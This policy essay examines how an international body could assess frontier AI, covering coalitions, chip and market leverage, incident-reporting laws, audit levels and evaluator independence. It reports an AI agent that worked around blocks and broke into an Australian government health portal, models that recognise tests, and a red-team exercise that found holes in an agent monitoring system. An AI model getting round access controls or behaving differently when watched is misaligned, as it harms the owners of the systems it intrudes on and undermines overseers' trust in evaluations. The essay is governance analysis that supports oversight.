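Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, will set out his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. The G20 is an obvious place to start because both the United States and China belong to it and its leaders created the Financial Stability Board. But the G20 works by consensus, and governments form coalitions of the willing when they do not expect everyone to agree.

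Some of the likely members have already made joint commitments. On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies adopted a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.

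The declaration creates no organisation. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. A body that dealt directly with developers might therefore recruit some American ones even if the US government had not joined.

Other European governments want a more formal arrangement. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister called on the EU to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.

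Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI developers that meet agreed safety requirements. These would include independent audits and tests before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article, says they want a common agenda ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

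Australia has started to do this alone. On 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, it announced plans for mandatory protections that would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date, or defined which models the protections would cover.

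### Do markets and chips give the members leverage?

Any coalition without the United States and China would have little of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of it, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent.

Trager argues that other countries could still put pressure on the United States and China, because both need foreign suppliers and want foreign customers. The Netherlands could refuse to export the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Developers that ignored the standards could also lose customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. He thinks this would push Washington and Beijing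 to join, and that their companies would have to follow the standards even if the two governments did not join.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, takes the opposite view in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs published in July, months before Trager's article. He thinks the red lines and crisis channels of nuclear arms control are good models for AI, but its means of enforcement are not. Inspectors can examine a reactor, while the data, algorithms, computing power and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy. He points out that within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

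Amir is right about algorithms and talent, but computing power is much less dispersed than he suggests, since two countries have about 90 per cent of it. The Huawei chip shows that China could make some advanced chips despite the controls, but not that it could make enough of them. China's computing capacity is about a fifth of America's. The controls may explain part of that gap, though American companies also had a head start and more money.

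The bigger difficulty for Trager's proposal is political, because it could require security partners of the United States to use chip controls against it. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and Germany and the Netherlands are its NATO allies. These countries have restricted chip technology mainly to slow China down, and largely because Washington asked them to. The National reports that even a new measure aimed at China has met opposition in the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based. The Dutch government seems very unlikely to cut off American chip production because Congress failed to pass an AI law.

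Threatening to cut off access to chips and chipmaking equipment would put little extra pressure on China, which already cannot legally buy the most advanced lithography machines or many of the best chips. Members could offer to relax these controls if China met the standard, which might be a strong incentive, but the United States would probably object. China can also retaliate. It controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

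Market access looks more promising, at least for modest demands. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after improving its privacy notices and adding an age check. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Meta refused. The code helps companies comply with a law they must obey to sell in Europe, whether or not they sign.

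How much a coalition can demand depends on what its standard would cost a developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose $8 billion a year in profit if the members closed their markets to it. If testing, audits and incident reports cost it $1 billion a year, it would comply, even if it expected only a quarter of the market to close, because it would still expect to lose $2 billion. But if the standard required it to delay each new model by six months, and this cost it $15 billion in sales to rivals, it would be better off leaving those markets. The threat of losing market access might therefore be enough to secure outside tests and honest reporting, but not a slowdown.

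Closing a market would also hurt the country that did it. Its companies and hospitals would lose some of the best models, and few members have developers that could build replacements. The American government could also retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

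Yet the administration also wants foreign customers. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says the administration aims to have American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible, partly to preserve American control over the technology. A large group of countries that refused uncertified models would obstruct that aim, while one country acting alone would have little effect and be easy to punish.

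This favours conditions on companies over conditions on countries. Under Trager's scheme, an American developer with excellent safety practices could lose its foreign customers because the United States had not passed the right laws. The developer might lobby for those laws, as banks in listed countries have lobbied for reform, but it could not solve the problem itself. Under LaForge and Orr's plan or Australia's, it could accept the tests and keep selling regardless of the US government's position. However, every country would need to judge developers itself or trust someone else's tests, while a certificate for the United States would cover all American developers.

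Neither approach would work well against models that anyone can download, because a country can stop a company from selling to its hospitals but cannot easily stop people from running a copy they already have. Trade conditions also would not reach secret government programmes. Trager concedes that covering them would take chip tracking and on-site inspections, and presents his proposed body as a foundation for stricter measures later.

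He still thinks the body would be worth creating without the two largest powers, since it could reduce risks from everywhere else. But he would prefer them to join, and would offer both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting either from the rules. Each power could protect itself if the group needed consensus to refuse a certificate, or shut the other out if it needed consensus to grant one. The FATF's rule for grades avoids both problems, because the assessors' proposal stands unless the whole plenary agrees to change it. Under a similar rule, the United States and China would have to let assessors from other countries make a decision that neither could overturn alone.

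## What would assessors of frontier AI have to check, and could they?

An international body could assess a country's oversight of its developers, a developer's own practices, or a particular AI system. One incident can lead to three different findings. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was looking up figures on medicine spending for an internal test, and it worked around the blocks it met. Assessors of the system would ask why it did so, assessors of the developer would ask why OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia only in September, and assessors of the United States would ask whether any authority there required OpenAI to look for such incidents and report them.

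Assessors can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An auditor may find a company's best-known product safe and miss a riskier model that only the company's staff use. A week after the auditor tests a model, the company may give it a new tool. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed to thieves. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the Medicare agent ran on an internal model, so a review of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

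Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Many of the group work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, but the Medicare case supports their view. A body that certifies countries would have to inspect some developers to find out whether the national regulator knew what they were doing, though it would not have to test every model itself.

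### An illustration: grading one standard

Suppose an international body adopts the standard "serious AI incidents are reported promptly" and sends assessors to the United States in December 2026. They give one grade for technical compliance and one for effectiveness, as the FATF does. The standard, the criteria and the grades below are invented, but the laws and the incident are real.

No federal statute covers the subject, so assessors would start with the laws of two states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

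| Invented criterion | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadline? | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Is a reasonable belief that an incident has happened enough? | No | Yes |
| Who receives the report? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
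| Do break-ins to other organisations' systems count? | Only in extreme cases | Probably only in extreme cases |
| Is the law in force at the time of the visit? | Yes | No |

New York's deadline for reporting safety incidents looks stricter than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that the governor proposed copying California's 15 days, but legislators restored the 72-hour limit. However, FATF assessors count only laws in force by the end of their visit, and under the same rule New York's Act would not yet count.

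The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness than the deadline. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and neither OpenAI nor Australia has suggested that it deceived the company, so SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. New York's Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it probably would not require one either.

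A report to California might not have reached the Australian government anyway. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says California may share such reports with the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, among others, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

The assessors might reasonably settle on "partially compliant". The United States could fairly object that a narrow definition keeps a small state office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but a break-in to a foreign government's server is not trivial.

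To judge effectiveness, assessors need to know what happened in practice. The agent got into the portal on 18 June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The report would have been due on 26 August if California's deadline had applied, or on about 14 August under New York's.

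OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Assessors need not accept this as an excuse, because a developer can send a short notice first and correct it later, as SB 53 allows. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Australia also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that someone read the email on 11 September, the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, and it first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A good standard would therefore also require governments to staff a contact point for developers.

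A deadline that runs from discovery has another flaw, which is that a developer that never looks for incidents can never be late. The assessors would have to judge how well developers detect incidents as well as how fast they report them. They might set the grades like this:

| Effectiveness | Evidence that would earn the grade |
|---|---|
| High | Developers search their records routinely and report almost every serious incident within days, to the authorities and to whoever it affected. Independent checks find next to nothing unreported. |
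| Substantial | Most reports arrive on time. Checks find some late or missing ones, but none of the gravest. |
| Moderate | Developers disclose many serious incidents, but often weeks late or only after someone else has noticed. |
| Low | The authorities usually learn of serious incidents by chance and cannot estimate how many they have missed. |

The Medicare breach seems consistent with a "moderate" grade. OpenAI found the problem itself and disclosed it, apparently without a legal duty to, but was slow to do both. But one case is not enough to assign a grade. Assessors would also want to see OpenAI's other incidents, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and those of its competitors. Above all, they would want to know how many incidents went unreported.

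They could estimate this by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report 30 break-ins in a year, and other organisations' security teams independently detect 20, including 12 that developers reported. Developers have then reported 60 per cent of the break-ins that outsiders detected, which suggests about 50 in total. The true number could be higher, because the most conspicuous break-ins are likely to be on both lists. The method also fails if victims detect very little. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own inquiry will examine why government systems missed the breach. If detection is poor, assessors would need access to developers' internal records so that they could check a sample.

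Without that access, they could not honestly award either of the top two grades, and they would have trouble telling "moderate" from "low".

### What a passed test is worth

Regulators and developers rely on model tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, but the tests are a weak guide to behaviour in normal use. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more for a complete system than for a single model, and more still for several agents working together.

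Part of the problem is that an agent can pass every test and still fail many times in wide use. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without breaking a rule, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate still runs up to about 0.3 per cent. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, that could mean about 30,000 failures daily. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

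The second assumption is becoming doubtful, because models increasingly recognise tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching. A model that passes may be safe or may have noticed the test, and more tests of the same kind do not show which. Some tests have also become too easy. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its most concrete tests of research ability as starting to "saturate", so they no longer register improvements.

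Tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal of their own. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers test results among the best evidence available. But an assessor who certified a system mainly on its test scores would be claiming more than the scores can support.

Assessors could put more weight on whether a developer would catch a misbehaving agent. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has tested this. In October 2026 it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. It had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. People do much of the attacking in such a trial, so the result depends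 less on whether a model detects that it is being tested. The trial does not measure how often agents misbehave, but it shows how good the monitoring is, which helps a regulator judge how far to trust a developer's incident reports.

### Who controls the evidence?

Most of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to companies, which can usually decide who sees it, whereas a FATF assessor can get most of the evidence they need from government files.

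METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 is the best example so far of what an outsider can obtain. Anthropic invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received scores for unreleased models, data on how the company used its computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

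In return for this access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's account, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it.

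Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing the details might increase the risk METR was studying. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the unpublished evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

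Companies do not always redact so much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Reviewers with privileged access can also be critical. In May 2026, METR said publicly that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

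Brundage and colleagues offer a way to describe how much an outsider's verdict is worth. They propose four levels of assurance, with costs and dates that they estimated in January 2026:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
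| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, safety records and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, all relevant staff and major decisions as the company makes them | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
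| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume large investments that would have had to begin soon after January. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come close to level 2 in length and access, but METR examined one question rather than the company's overall safety.

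Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That is reasonable when a company invites them in and has little to lose. It would be much less reasonable under the proposals to close markets to developers or countries that fail, because a bad result could then cost a company billions of dollars. Penalties that harsh would therefore require audits at level 3 or 4, but Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible when they wrote. For now, a body would be wiser to attach modest consequences to its findings.

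They also suggest that auditors give their full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, but publish only a summary. This resembles the nuclear industry's confidential reviews, except that the public would learn the conclusions. It would work better if a second group of experts, with no ties to the developer, read the full report and said publicly whether the evidence supported the summary. At Anthropic, such readers could have checked METR's reasoning without revealing details that would help competitors.

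An international team would find this harder to arrange. China was among the six countries that supplied assessors for Singapore's FATF evaluation, and the US government is unlikely to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's research data. As a compromise, the American regulator could hold the full reports and let a few assessors acceptable to both sides read a sample on its premises, without taking copies. SB 53 goes a small way towards this. It lets developers redact the safety documents they have to publish, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the full text for five years. It does not give foreign assessors a right to see that text.

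### Reviews that take longer than a model lasts

Leading developers now release models every few weeks, while a FATF evaluation allows at least 29 weeks just between the end of the visit and the plenary debate. A developer with a new model every six weeks would release four or five in that time. A report on particular systems would mostly cover old ones by the time it was published.

Even much faster reviews fall behind. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. On 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off date, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research.

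The three objects of assessment change at different speeds, so they may need to be reviewed at different intervals. A country's laws and the powers of its regulator may stay the same for years, so a full review every two or three years could be enough. A company's procedures change faster, and a system's settings can change overnight. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, automated monitoring of fast-moving ones, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also want every finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds. For example, a favourable finding might lapse if the developer gave its agents access to the internet.

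Voluntary reviews triggered by events have begun. METR published a short independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and in July 2026 it proposed what outside investigators should ask after such incidents, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. A permanent body would need triggers that the developer does not control. One could be a formal complaint from an affected government, which would have allowed Australia to start a review in September. Another could be a change in the law on which a country's grade was based.

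A review that starts after an incident can't prevent it, but reviewing every release may leave assessors too little time to be useful. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

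Governments could require developers to wait for the tests, but each developer would then fall behind any competitor that did not have to wait. If governments are unwilling to require this, assessors would do better to examine how a developer decides to release its models and then check a few releases thoroughly, rather than check every release briefly.

### Finding independent assessors

Evaluators get so little time partly because they depend on the companies for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't get access to the next model.

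Many of the most experienced evaluators also have ties to developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. These ties do not prove that anyone has softened a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is evidence of some independence. Still, a foreign government deciding whether to admit a company's models would want guarantees that do not depend on the evaluator's integrity alone.

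Finding qualified auditors is probably harder than paying for them. At about $1 million each, level 2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House document in September would cost about $6 million, and METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But auditors have to understand the latest systems, computer security and how large companies make decisions, and developers want to hire the same people. Auditors also need good security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

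A body that reviewed countries would need fewer people than the FATF network, because only a handful of countries have leading developers. Governments could lend staff from their testing institutes. But a few members did most of the technical work in the Network's joint exercises, so the same few countries might supply most of the assessors, and some of those countries have developers of their own to protect.

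Laws could strengthen auditors' position. New York dropped outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. International assessors could read a sample of these audits and check some of the findings themselves, which would be much quicker than auditing the developers from scratch. How much they learned would depend on what Illinois lets auditors see and who chooses the auditors.

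Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditing firms. They also want an official body to accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as the United States supervises the accountants of listed companies. At level 3 and above, they say, the company under audit should not be the one paying. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, it will charge large developers a fee to fund the state's oversight office. An international body could collect a similar fee through its members and assign the auditors itself, so that developers would pay for the system without hiring their own auditors.
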